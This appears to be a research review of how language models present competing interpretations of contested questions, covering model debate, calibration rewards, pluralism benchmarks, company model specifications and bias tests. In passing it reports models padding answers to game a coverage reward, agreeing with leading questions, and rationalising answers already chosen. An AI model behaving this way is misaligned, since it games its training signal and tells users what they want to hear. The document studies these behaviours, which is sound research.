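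The copies often seemed to change their answers before reasoning about the arguments. Batra and colleagues interrupted them right after they read the others' messages and made them answer immediately. When a copy of Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer in a debate, it had already given the new answer at this point in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in the control. Much of its later reasoning may therefore have justified a choice it had already made.

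For a contested question, the answers before the debate can be more informative than the agreement after it. Suppose three copies of a model each named a cause of the burnt town, with the probability of naming each cause proportional to the evidence for it. All three would name the same cause only 17% of the time. Otherwise, their first answers would show a user at least two possible causes, while a debate that ended in agreement would leave only one.

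Debate between different models has worked better. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had pairs of models discuss questions about cultural norms. After the debate, the individual models were more accurate than single-model baselines in 19 of 21 settings, and the final joint answers beat self-reflection in 20 of 21. Different models may make different mistakes, so they have more to correct in each other. The study measured accuracy but not whether the final answer preserved a reasonable disagreement.

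### Content or hedging words?

Deleting the hedging words from an answer is one way to check whether asking for several interpretations changed its content. "Some sources suggest that an earthquake may have destroyed the town" becomes "An earthquake destroyed the town", so the hedges added no second interpretation. "The fallen walls favour an earthquake, but the arrowheads favour an attack" has no hedging words to delete and gives two interpretations with evidence for each.

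The evidence that a request changes the content of what a model writes is strongest when the request is for something a reader can check, such as which answers conflict or which of the model's claims a source contradicts. Asking for a list produces more answers but doesn't ensure that their probabilities are right. The evidence is weaker for general requests to be cautious or balanced. The detailed prompt in the ConflictScore test suggested phrases such as "some sources suggest" and "it is possible that", which a model can add to a one-sided report without mentioning the other side.

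Hedging words can also mislead readers about probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions, and that larger models don't reliably avoid this. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 30% chance and its reader takes the word to mean 15%, the reader will dismiss an interpretation to which the model gave twice that probability. Asking for a number removes that misunderstanding, even if the number is a rough estimate.

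## Can training teach models to give several weighted readings?

Developers can also change training rewards so that models give several interpretations without being asked. A binary reward gives credit only for the right answer, so a model scores best by always giving the single answer it rates most likely. Two newer methods also reward accurate statements of uncertainty, but they need questions with known answers. Contested questions rarely have them, so other researchers have trained and tested models against the range of views people hold.

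### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

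If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The second lowers the reward as the stated confidence moves further from the true probability that the answer is right. The model therefore earns the most reward by giving its most probable answer and stating that probability accurately.

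In the burnt-town example, "earthquake, 47%" scores 0.22 on average, "attack, 40%" scores 0.16, and "earthquake, 100%" scores −0.07. An honest answer never averages below zero, because p² can't be negative, so the model has no reason to withhold an uncertain answer. But under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for hallucination, it could score higher by saying "I don't know".

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would backfire here because they penalise confident mistakes without limit. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest answer "earthquake, 47%" would earn about −0.22 on average, while "volcano, 0%" would earn 0, even in a region with no volcanoes. The model could learn to give absurd answers with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that scoring rules with a limited penalty can avoid this.

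They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the results with those from training on a binary reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

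| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, then a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The binary-reward model answered 37% of the training-type questions wrongly and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the other tests, the figures were 46% and 0.46. A model that always claimed to be certain would get the same results. On the training-type questions, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other tests, it roughly halved the calibration error, to 0.21, which is still large.

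Prompting the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty helped only a little. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip that analysis, its calibration error on familiar questions was still just 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A confidence score for one answer doesn't tell the user what the alternatives are. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer could be right, the total should be at most 1. It was close to 1 on familiar questions but often higher on unfamiliar ones. A user might therefore read in one conversation that there is a 70% chance an earthquake destroyed a town, and in another that there is a 60% chance an attack destroyed it.

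### Rewarding a set of answers

Puri and colleagues extended the method to answers that contain several possibilities. In Multi-Answer RL, the model gives K different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is

R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer is in the answer key, and qᵢ is the model's confidence in it. A reply that repeats an answer earns nothing. If a question has only one right answer, the model also loses a separate reward for correct formatting when its confidences add up to more than 1.

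Suppose the model lists all three causes of the burnt town and the key records the true one. The first part of the reward is then always 1, so only the confidences matter. If the model reports honest confidences, the average penalty for a confidence of p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for the earthquake, 0.24 for the attack and 0.12 for the accident, with a mean of 0.20. If the model instead puts full confidence in the earthquake, it is wrong 8 times in 15, and each time two of its three confidences are off by 1, so the average penalty is 8/15 × 2/3, or 0.36.

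| Earthquake | Attack | Accidental fire | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The penalty strongly discourages false certainty but gives a model little incentive to get the weights exactly right. Treating the three causes as equally likely raises the average penalty by only 0.02 compared with answering honestly. On any single question, the penalty for the honest answer ranges from 0.15 to 0.38, depending on which cause turns out to be true, so a model would need many similar questions to learn from such a small average difference.

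The first part of the reward favors listing the accident, because replacing it with the impossible volcano would lower the chance that the list contains the true cause from 1 to 0.87.

### Results on diagnosis

Puri and colleagues trained another small open model, Qwen3-8B. Their main test used DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases in which the answer key lists every condition that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Fansi Tchango and colleagues, who released the dataset in 2022, generated the patients by computer, so a model may score well partly because it has learned the patterns of the program that made them.

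The table compares three ways of getting three diagnoses: asking a single-answer model three times, prompting that same model for a list, and training a model to give lists. It shows each method with and without a reward for calibration.

| Reward | How the model gave three diagnoses | Correct answers (score) | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Single-answer model, asked three times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
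| Correctness only | Single-answer model, prompted for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Correctness only | Trained to give a list | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| With calibration | Single-answer model, asked three times | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| With calibration | Single-answer model, prompted for a list | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| With calibration | Trained to give a list | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Training models to give lists of answers worked better than prompting them for lists under both rewards. The difference was greater with the calibration reward, where prompting a model trained to give single answers for a list scored worse than asking it the same question three times. Learning to state calibrated confidence in one answer evidently doesn't teach a model to produce good alternatives.

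Puri and colleagues call the score "coverage", but two different measures could go by that name. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate them as follows:

coverage = (defensible readings in the answer) / (all defensible readings)

validity = (defensible readings in the answer) / (all readings in the answer)

Puri and colleagues define their score as the share of the model's answers that are correct, which is validity.

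The numbers don't quite fit that definition. If 79% of the diagnoses were right but only 42% of the first ones, then more than 95% of the second and third must have been right, which is hard to believe unless the researchers marked the first answer more strictly. In a programming test, the same score exceeds 1, so it must be the number of correct answers in each set of three. If the diagnosis score is also a count, only about a quarter of the diagnoses were right. However, an appendix gives 0.68 for lists of three and lower figures for longer lists, which fits a share better than a count. Training beats prompting on either interpretation, since both gave three different diagnoses nearly every time, but the share of diagnoses that were right is uncertain.

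The main drawback of lists is a less accurate first answer. Its accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42 with the correctness reward and from 0.55 to 0.43 with the calibration reward. Prompting for a list caused a drop at least as large, so the loss seems to come from giving a list rather than from training for one. The reward may contribute, because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. But on the programming test, the first answer's accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49 with the correctness reward.

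Listing several answers at once also took less computation. On diagnosis, a model trained to do this used 677 tokens to give three answers, while a single-answer model used 1,191 to work through the case three times.

### What the confidences mean

The calibration reward worked well on diagnosis. The first answer's calibration error was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to give lists without that reward. The reward worked less well on trivia questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs missing. The list-giving model trained with the reward had an error of 0.31 on these questions, compared with 0.13 for a single-answer model trained with the same kind of reward.

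Puri and colleagues traced the problem to the model's strong tendency to make its confidences add up to 1. The right answer was among the model's three answers on fewer than 30% of these questions, so an accurate total would usually have been well below 1. The rules allowed a lower total, but the model did not learn during training that this would increase its reward. For the burnt town, a list that always adds up to 1 gives no probability to unlisted causes, such as an earthquake during a siege or something nobody has thought of.

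The meaning of the numbers also depends on the answer key. One patient in DDXPlus was a 61-year-old man who was coughing up blood. The key listed nine possible conditions, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and angina. The model answered pulmonary embolism with confidence 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. Its top-ranked diagnosis was not in the key, but the other two were, so the validity was 67% (two of three answers) and the coverage was 22% (two of nine conditions).

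A doctor would probably take 0.45 as the chance that the man has a pulmonary embolism, but this training rewards the model for predicting whether the key *lists* that condition. If a key for the burnt town listed all three causes as plausible, a well-calibrated model would give each one a confidence near 1 instead of weights of 0.47, 0.40 and 0.13. Training can teach a model how likely each reading is only if the key records what happened, not just what experts consider possible.

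Another approach turns several candidate answers into one vaguer claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sample many answers from a model and group them by meaning. They start with the most common answer, gradually add others, and have a model write a claim that fits the set at each step. They then use questions with known answers to find how vague the claims must be to keep errors below a chosen limit. For example, if a model's answers for the largest US city are split between New York and Los Angeles, it could answer "a coastal city".

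Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to do this rewriting directly. The method makes answers more reliable but leaves out the alternatives. "A sudden disaster destroyed the town" is true under all three readings, but a reader couldn't tell from it that archaeologists are weighing an earthquake against an attack.

### When there is no answer key

There is no answer key for checking a model's view on whether a city should have fewer cars. For such questions, researchers use the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a response as Overton-pluralistic if it contains all the potentially reasonable answers in the window.

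The same paper describes two other aims. In steerable pluralism, a model adopts a particular perspective on request. In distributional pluralism, its answers vary in the same proportions as those of a population. Overton pluralism is closest to holding competing interpretations, because it requires a single answer to contain the different views.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) presents a training method meant to make a model's probabilities match the real spread of answers to a question. Models trained this way had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases when compared with versions that had only been pre-trained and with ordinary instruction-tuned versions. For the Gemma and Qwen families, ordinary instruction tuning made calibration worse than in the pre-trained model in all ten comparisons. But this aim differs from teaching a model to give several weighted readings, because even a perfectly calibrated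 model would still give each user only one answer.

Ordinary post-training may already move some of the variety between answers into each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training is harmless, because it comes from models dropping irrelevant and unhelpful material and writing longer answers that combine what the base model would have spread over several. If so, measurements of variety across repeated answers, like those on Olmo 3, overstate what readers lose. How much they overstate it would depend on the question, since many chatbot answers to debate questions still gave only one side.

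### Measuring coverage with people

To measure Overton pluralism, researchers need to know which views exist and whether an answer represents them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected both from 1,208 participants who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 about political topics such as gun control and tariffs and 45 about broader values, such as "Is piracy theft?"

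Each participant worked on three questions. For each, they wrote down their own view and rated how well answers from eight models represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also marked whether they agreed with statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average.

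This is much stricter than the rule in the DeepTRACE audit, which counted an answer as two-sided if it had one opposing sentence. An answer can mention a view and still fail to cover it if the people who hold that view find the description thin or unfair.

A model's score is its average coverage over the questions. Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, so an answer typically left out more than half of the viewpoints. All eight models' answers combined would have covered only 69%. On gun control, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, and the other seven models covered none.

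These models date from early 2025 or before. In a later test on the political questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how people would rate three newer models. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. The best older models scored 0.36 with human ratings (o4-mini) and 0.33 with predicted ratings (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the newer models were not clearly better.

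The number of viewpoints is an estimate. Each question had about 60 participants, whom the method divided into three to 19 groups. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so some of the viewpoints are closely related. The basic score also counts a tiny group as much as a majority. On a question about gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of the participants held one of those two. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity.

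Covering more perspectives does not always make an answer better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the OvertonBench score always improves as an answer includes more perspectives, even though adding one group's perspective may make another group approve of the answer less, and a longer answer is harder to read. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model can raise its coverage by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports, so they recommend measuring validity too.

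How a user asks a question can also reduce coverage. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* split people's written responses into separate claims and found that models' answers included fewer of them when the user revealed a belief. This fits the finding that chatbots tend to support the premise of a leading question. A model could therefore score well on neutral questions but omit rival views when a user has already taken a side.

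### Training for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to cover more views without being asked to. They started with descriptions of social situations, each paired with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They then removed near-duplicate perspectives and had a model add new ones until every situation had at least five.

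The training needed an automatic way to tell whether an answer covered a perspective. Fu and colleagues trained a program to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning. It pairs a sentence from the answer with a reference perspective only if each is the other's best match and the similarity is high enough. It then removes both and looks for the next pair. Without this one-to-one matching, several sentences could match the same reference perspective, and the answer would seem to cover more than it did.

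The model first imitated 16,000 examples written by a larger model, then went through reinforcement learning. Leaving out some details of how the points increase, the reward was

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Uniqueness is the share of the listed perspectives that differ from one another, and format is worth up to 0.2. When the researchers removed the uniqueness reward, one model's answers kept getting longer during training because the model was padding them to raise its coverage. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage did more harm, lowering the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

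Fu and colleagues tested the models on new situations from the same collection and on OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their own test uses a scale of 0 to 100 to estimate how strongly an answer implies each reference perspective.

| Model | Fu and colleagues' test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
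| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped the small model on both tests. The trained model beat a prompted GPT-5.4, a much larger frontier model, on the test that resembled its training data, but fell slightly behind on questions whose viewpoints came from people. Some of what it learned was probably specific to machine-written perspectives, such as how they divide up an issue. But it still came close to GPT-5.4 on the questions with human viewpoints, so some of what it learned carries over to new questions.

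The reward has no term for validity. If an answer covers every reference perspective and adds one that nobody holds, its coverage stays at 100%, and its uniqueness doesn't fall as long as the invented perspective differs from the others. For the burnt town, "earthquake, attack, accident" and "earthquake, attack, accident, volcano" would get the same reward. Fu and colleagues did not report how often their models invented perspectives. The reward also doesn't depend on how well supported each perspective is, so the training teaches a model to give several readings but not to weight them.

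### Opinions are not evidence

People's views may differ from the readings that the evidence supports. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* counts an answer as reasonable if it has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt this definition, but their method measures only what people think. Their reference set can therefore include a popular belief that has no evidence, and it will leave out a well-supported reading that no participant has heard of.

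Suppose 60 museum visitors hear about the burnt town. Forty think enemies attacked it, 15 blame an accident and five blame a curse. The walls all fell in one direction, but nobody mentions an earthquake because only a specialist would recognize that sign. The table shows how two possible answers score, first against the visitors' views and then against the three readings that the finds support.

| Answer | Coverage and validity, visitors' views | Coverage and validity, supported readings |
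|---|---|---|
| Attack, accident, curse | 100% | 67% |
| Earthquake, attack, accident | 67% | 100% |

The answer that reflects the visitors' opinions scores perfectly on the first measure, although it omits the leading explanation and includes one with no support. Weighting the views by popularity would not help, because it would give the attack a weight of 0.67 and the earthquake a weight of 0. A model trained on the visitors' views would learn to leave out the earthquake.

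Measuring opinions makes sense when a question is about values. If many people believe that piracy is theft, an overview of the debate should include their position, and no physical evidence could show that they are mistaken. But the number of people who believe an account of what happened is usually weak evidence for it, since many of them may have heard it from the same source. In a country where most people accepted the official denial of the Kyshtym disaster, a model could get a high coverage score only through the false balance that Ortu and colleagues count as an error.

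Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions for OvertonBench that depend on values rather than on recalling facts, and from those they excluded any that need specialised knowledge. They don't claim to measure how models handle evidence, and their criteria would rule out most historical and scientific disputes. A high score is therefore a good sign that a model can describe other people's positions in terms they accept, which is useful in any dispute, but it isn't evidence that the model can tell which positions the facts support.

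Conversely, a model with perfectly calibrated confidences might give the curse a probability close to zero and leave it out. That would be the right answer for an archaeologist, but the model would score lower on OvertonBench for omitting a view that some participants held. A model trained to do well on DDXPlus could also still describe moral or political positions poorly, because that training doesn't require it to represent anyone's opinion fairly.

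Researchers could combine the two lines of research by replacing the general public with specialists who have all studied the same evidence. The specialists could propose readings, vote on which are defensible, and rate how well an answer presents each. Wu and Bodhwani note that a reference set always depends on who proposed the views and who judged them. They surveyed research up to October 2026 and found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, all of which used a whole population as the reference. Specialists can also share a mistaken assumption, but their disagreements would at least be about the evidence.

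Developers could also use disputes that later evidence has settled. If a letter turned up proving what happened to the burnt town, they could show a model only the arrowheads and the walls, ask for several readings with a confidence in each, and apply Puri and colleagues' reward. The model must not already know about the letter, which is hard to ensure for a famous case. The settled disputes may also be unrepresentative, because some were probably settled only when events had left unusually clear traces. A model trained on them could become too confident about disputes where no such traces survive.

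## When should a model give several readings, and when should it commit?

A model that can give several weighted readings may still give them at the wrong time. It might present a settled question as disputed, or give a survey of opinions to someone who needs a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about this for their models.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, says that a model discussing a disputed topic should describe the significant views fairly and present the strongest arguments for each. It should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. When there is no valid opposing view, the model should answer directly. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should answer "yes"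 rather than call the question complex.

How widely a view is accepted can differ from how well the evidence supports it. In a 200-word answer about the burnt town, the earthquake would get about 93 words if the model divided the space by evidence and none if it divided the space by museum visitors' opinions. OpenAI gives preference to views with support from reliable sources, which would rule out the curse, but its sentence about proportion doesn't rank evidence above acceptance.

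One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles a case of contested evidence. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has confirmed a reason. A good answer gives a reason that appears in news reports, adds a second possible reason, and says that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI lists two bad answers. One states a single reason as fact, and the other says only that the reason is hard to know and that it's all speculation.

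OpenAI also wants a model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when a mistake would be serious. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This order doesn't settle when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4 points, and an answer has probability p of being right. The average scores are

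confident: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

hedged: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Hedging then scores better than silence when p is above 0.5, and confidence scores better than hedging when p is above 0.75. If a confident wrong answer lost only 2 points, the confident answer would average 4p − 2, which is twice the hedged score, so hedging would never be the best choice. With either set of points, a model that gave the earthquake a probability of 0.47 would do best to stay silent, because the ranking does not include an answer that compares three causes.

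The October 2025 rules also discouraged percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. A model with a leading guess was supposed to use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". For the burnt town, "I think it was an earthquake" is honest, but it doesn't tell the reader that an attack is almost as likely.

### Leading questions and later versions

Two of OpenAI's rules are relevant to leading questions, which often produced one-sided answers in the audits. Under one, the facts in an answer shouldn't change with the user's phrasing. Under the other, a model should generally argue for one side when asked to, for example that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. A leading question like "Why should we ban bottled water?" falls somewhere between a question of fact and a request for an argument.

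OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override, so that any change of stance is visible. An August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec came out on 29 October 2026 and organises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. Under that rule, a "why" question probably doesn't justify leaving out the other side.

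A developer can still make a model take a side without the user's knowledge. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, so it argues against the policy when a user asks for its view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, but allows this in other companies' products. It has committed never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

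In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The question about tall people has the same weakness, because a correct answer shows only that the model can recognise a question with no dispute.

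Written rules also describe goals that models may not yet meet. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text and models may generalise in unintended ways.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates the two kinds of question more explicitly. Claude should offer balanced information when informed people disagree because their values differ or because the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally state the conclusion plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. Anthropic warns that even-handedness does not justify false balance, and it also wants Claude's confidence to be calibrated.

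Deciding which kind of question a user has asked is hard because many disputes combine both kinds. For example, people disagree about how much a carbon tax would cut emissions and about who should pay for it. A model could commit to an answer on one part and present several positions on the other.

### The companies' tests of even-handedness

Both companies have tested their models for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions of a prompt, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering one side more than the other, escalating the user's charged language, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to engage.

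OpenAI found that its models were nearly objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all ChatGPT traffic, most of which isn't about politics, so it doesn't conflict with the DeepTRACE finding that GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions.

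Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, and recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
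| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The second column shows that the first is a poor guide to any one answer. A model counts as even-handed by this measure if it writes an equally forceful essay for each side, even though each reader sees only one essay. GPT-5's two reports on bottled water might well have counted as even-handed too.

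Neither test measures how well a model weighs evidence. Suppose one prompt asks for the evidence that vaccines cause autism, and the other for the evidence that they don't. Equally thorough and persuasive answers would look even-handed, even though the evidence overwhelmingly shows that vaccines don't cause autism. The tests are more informative about disputes over values, where no such evidence exists.

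*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that people on each side of a controversy should judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. As many as possible should approve, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. Stray argues that accuracy isn't enough, because true facts can mislead, and that "objectivity" is too incoherent to be useful.

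Equal approval works less well when new evidence favours one side. Suppose 70% of the archaeologists in each camp approve of an answer that compares the earthquake and attack explanations. A letter then proves that attackers burnt the town, and the model updates its answer. If approval in the earthquake camp falls to 30%, the new answer is more accurate but less neutral by this definition. Stray's proposal concerns controversial political topics, where accuracy and equal approval should conflict less often.

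In March 2026, OpenAI released a broader set of tests, Model Spec Evals, that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. These tests can reveal rules a model often breaks, but a few examples can't show whether it handles the wide range of contested questions well.

### What readers do with several answers

The rules assume that readers benefit from seeing more than one view. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler case, in which an AI contradicts itself. They asked 252 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and answered three comprehension questions. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

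Contradictory passages lowered participants' rating of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their comprehension by 0.13. The comprehension gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right. Unadjusted average scores were similar for people who saw consistent and contradictory passages. The gain was clear with two passages but not significant with three.

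Disagreement may not explain all of the benefit of a second passage. In simulations based on the same data, two passages helped more as the AI became more accurate, even though contradictions became rarer. Reading the same material twice may have helped too.

Lee and colleagues also counted how many participants gave up their first answer to follow the AI. The table combines their figures into two groups. In the first, participants read a single passage or several that agreed. In the second, they read three passages, one of which disagreed with the other two.

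| Participant's first answer | One view shown | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the AI was mostly right | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |
| Right, and the AI was mostly wrong | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

When the AI presented only the wrong answer, all but one of the people who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Adding a dissenting passage helped some of them keep the right answer, but it also stopped a similar share of those who had started with a wrong answer from correcting it. The disagreement seems to have made people more independent without making them better at telling which passages were right. The groups were small, so these proportions are rough.

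Participants who noticed the contradiction often had little basis for choosing between the passages. Some picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, and one was confident in Germany because two of the three passages named it. The passages didn't explain why they disagreed or how likely each was to be right. An answer that gave the evidence for each reading and how much weight it deserved might help more, but this experiment didn't test one.

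Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested how people respond to stated uncertainty by having 404 participants answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

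In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the wording was changed to match its internal confidence. A long overview of several readings could therefore increase trust just by being long, unless it also states how uncertain the model is.

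### The case for committing

False balance does the most harm on settled questions. A reader who is given accounts of the Kyshtym explosion and the official denial side by side could conclude that historians are divided, and would then be further from the truth than a reader who was told only about the explosion.

Many readers also need to decide what to do, and a list of possibilities isn't enough for that. Suppose a council is planning a museum beside the burnt town, and earthquake-proofing the museum is worth the cost if there is at least a one-in-ten chance that an earthquake destroyed the town. The council should clearly pay for it at a probability of 0.47, and should also have paid at 0.11, when only the arrowheads were known. The model can therefore commit to a recommendation while leaving the cause open, and the recommendation may still hold if the most likely explanation changes.

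Some hedges contain no information. "Many factors may have contributed to the town's destruction" could be said of any ruined town. OpenAI gives an example of a better hedge, in which a model estimates that 100 to 150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age. The range is uncertain, but it still rules out numbers like ten or a thousand.

### The case for keeping readings open

A reader can correct a model's mistake only if the answer shows where the mistake might be, for example by stating that the attack reading depends on the date of the arrowheads. The Nobel experiment suggests that readers' own knowledge isn't enough, since 18 of 19 gave up a correct answer when they saw no alternative.

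Committing to one reading is a bigger problem when many people rely on the same model. If a chatbot wrongly tells a million people that an earthquake destroyed the town, nobody who relied on it has heard the right explanation. If it instead chose a cause at random for each answer, with probabilities that matched the evidence, some people would hear the right one, but more would be misinformed on average. Comparing the causes in every answer avoids both problems.

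Asking a second chatbot may not help. ModelCompare's *Every AI model has the same “controversial” take on humans* (2026) describes an informal test of 12 models from ten labs in three countries. Each model was asked three times for its most controversial opinion of humans, and 29 of the 35 answers were that people care more about belonging than about truth. The prompt forbade hedging and asked for an opinion, so the result doesn't show how models interpret evidence. But it suggests that agreement between chatbots from different companies can be weaker confirmation than it looks.

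### A settled question and an open one

A model that gives each account attention in proportion to the evidence should answer very differently about Kyshtym and the burnt town. For Kyshtym, suppose the explosion has a probability of 0.99 given the evidence, which is if anything too low. Suppose also that readers fully believe an account presented alone, and consider accounts of equal length equally probable. The table shows how far their belief in the leading account would then be from the probability the evidence supports.

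| Answer | Kyshtym: explosion (0.99) | Burnt town: earthquake (0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading account only | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Every account at equal length | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Accounts with correct weights | 0 | 0 |

For Kyshtym, a model should say that a tank of nuclear waste exploded, and mention the official denial as part of the history, not as a rival explanation. For the burnt town, it should say that an earthquake is slightly more likely than an attack and that an accident is possible, and explain which finds support each reading.

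Most disputes fall between these two cases. When there are only two readings, presenting them as equally likely leaves readers closer to the evidence if the more likely one has a probability below 0.75. Above 0.75, naming only the more likely reading brings them closer. Giving each reading its correct probability is more accurate than either approach, so the choice between committing and presenting a balanced list matters most when a model can't weigh the evidence well.

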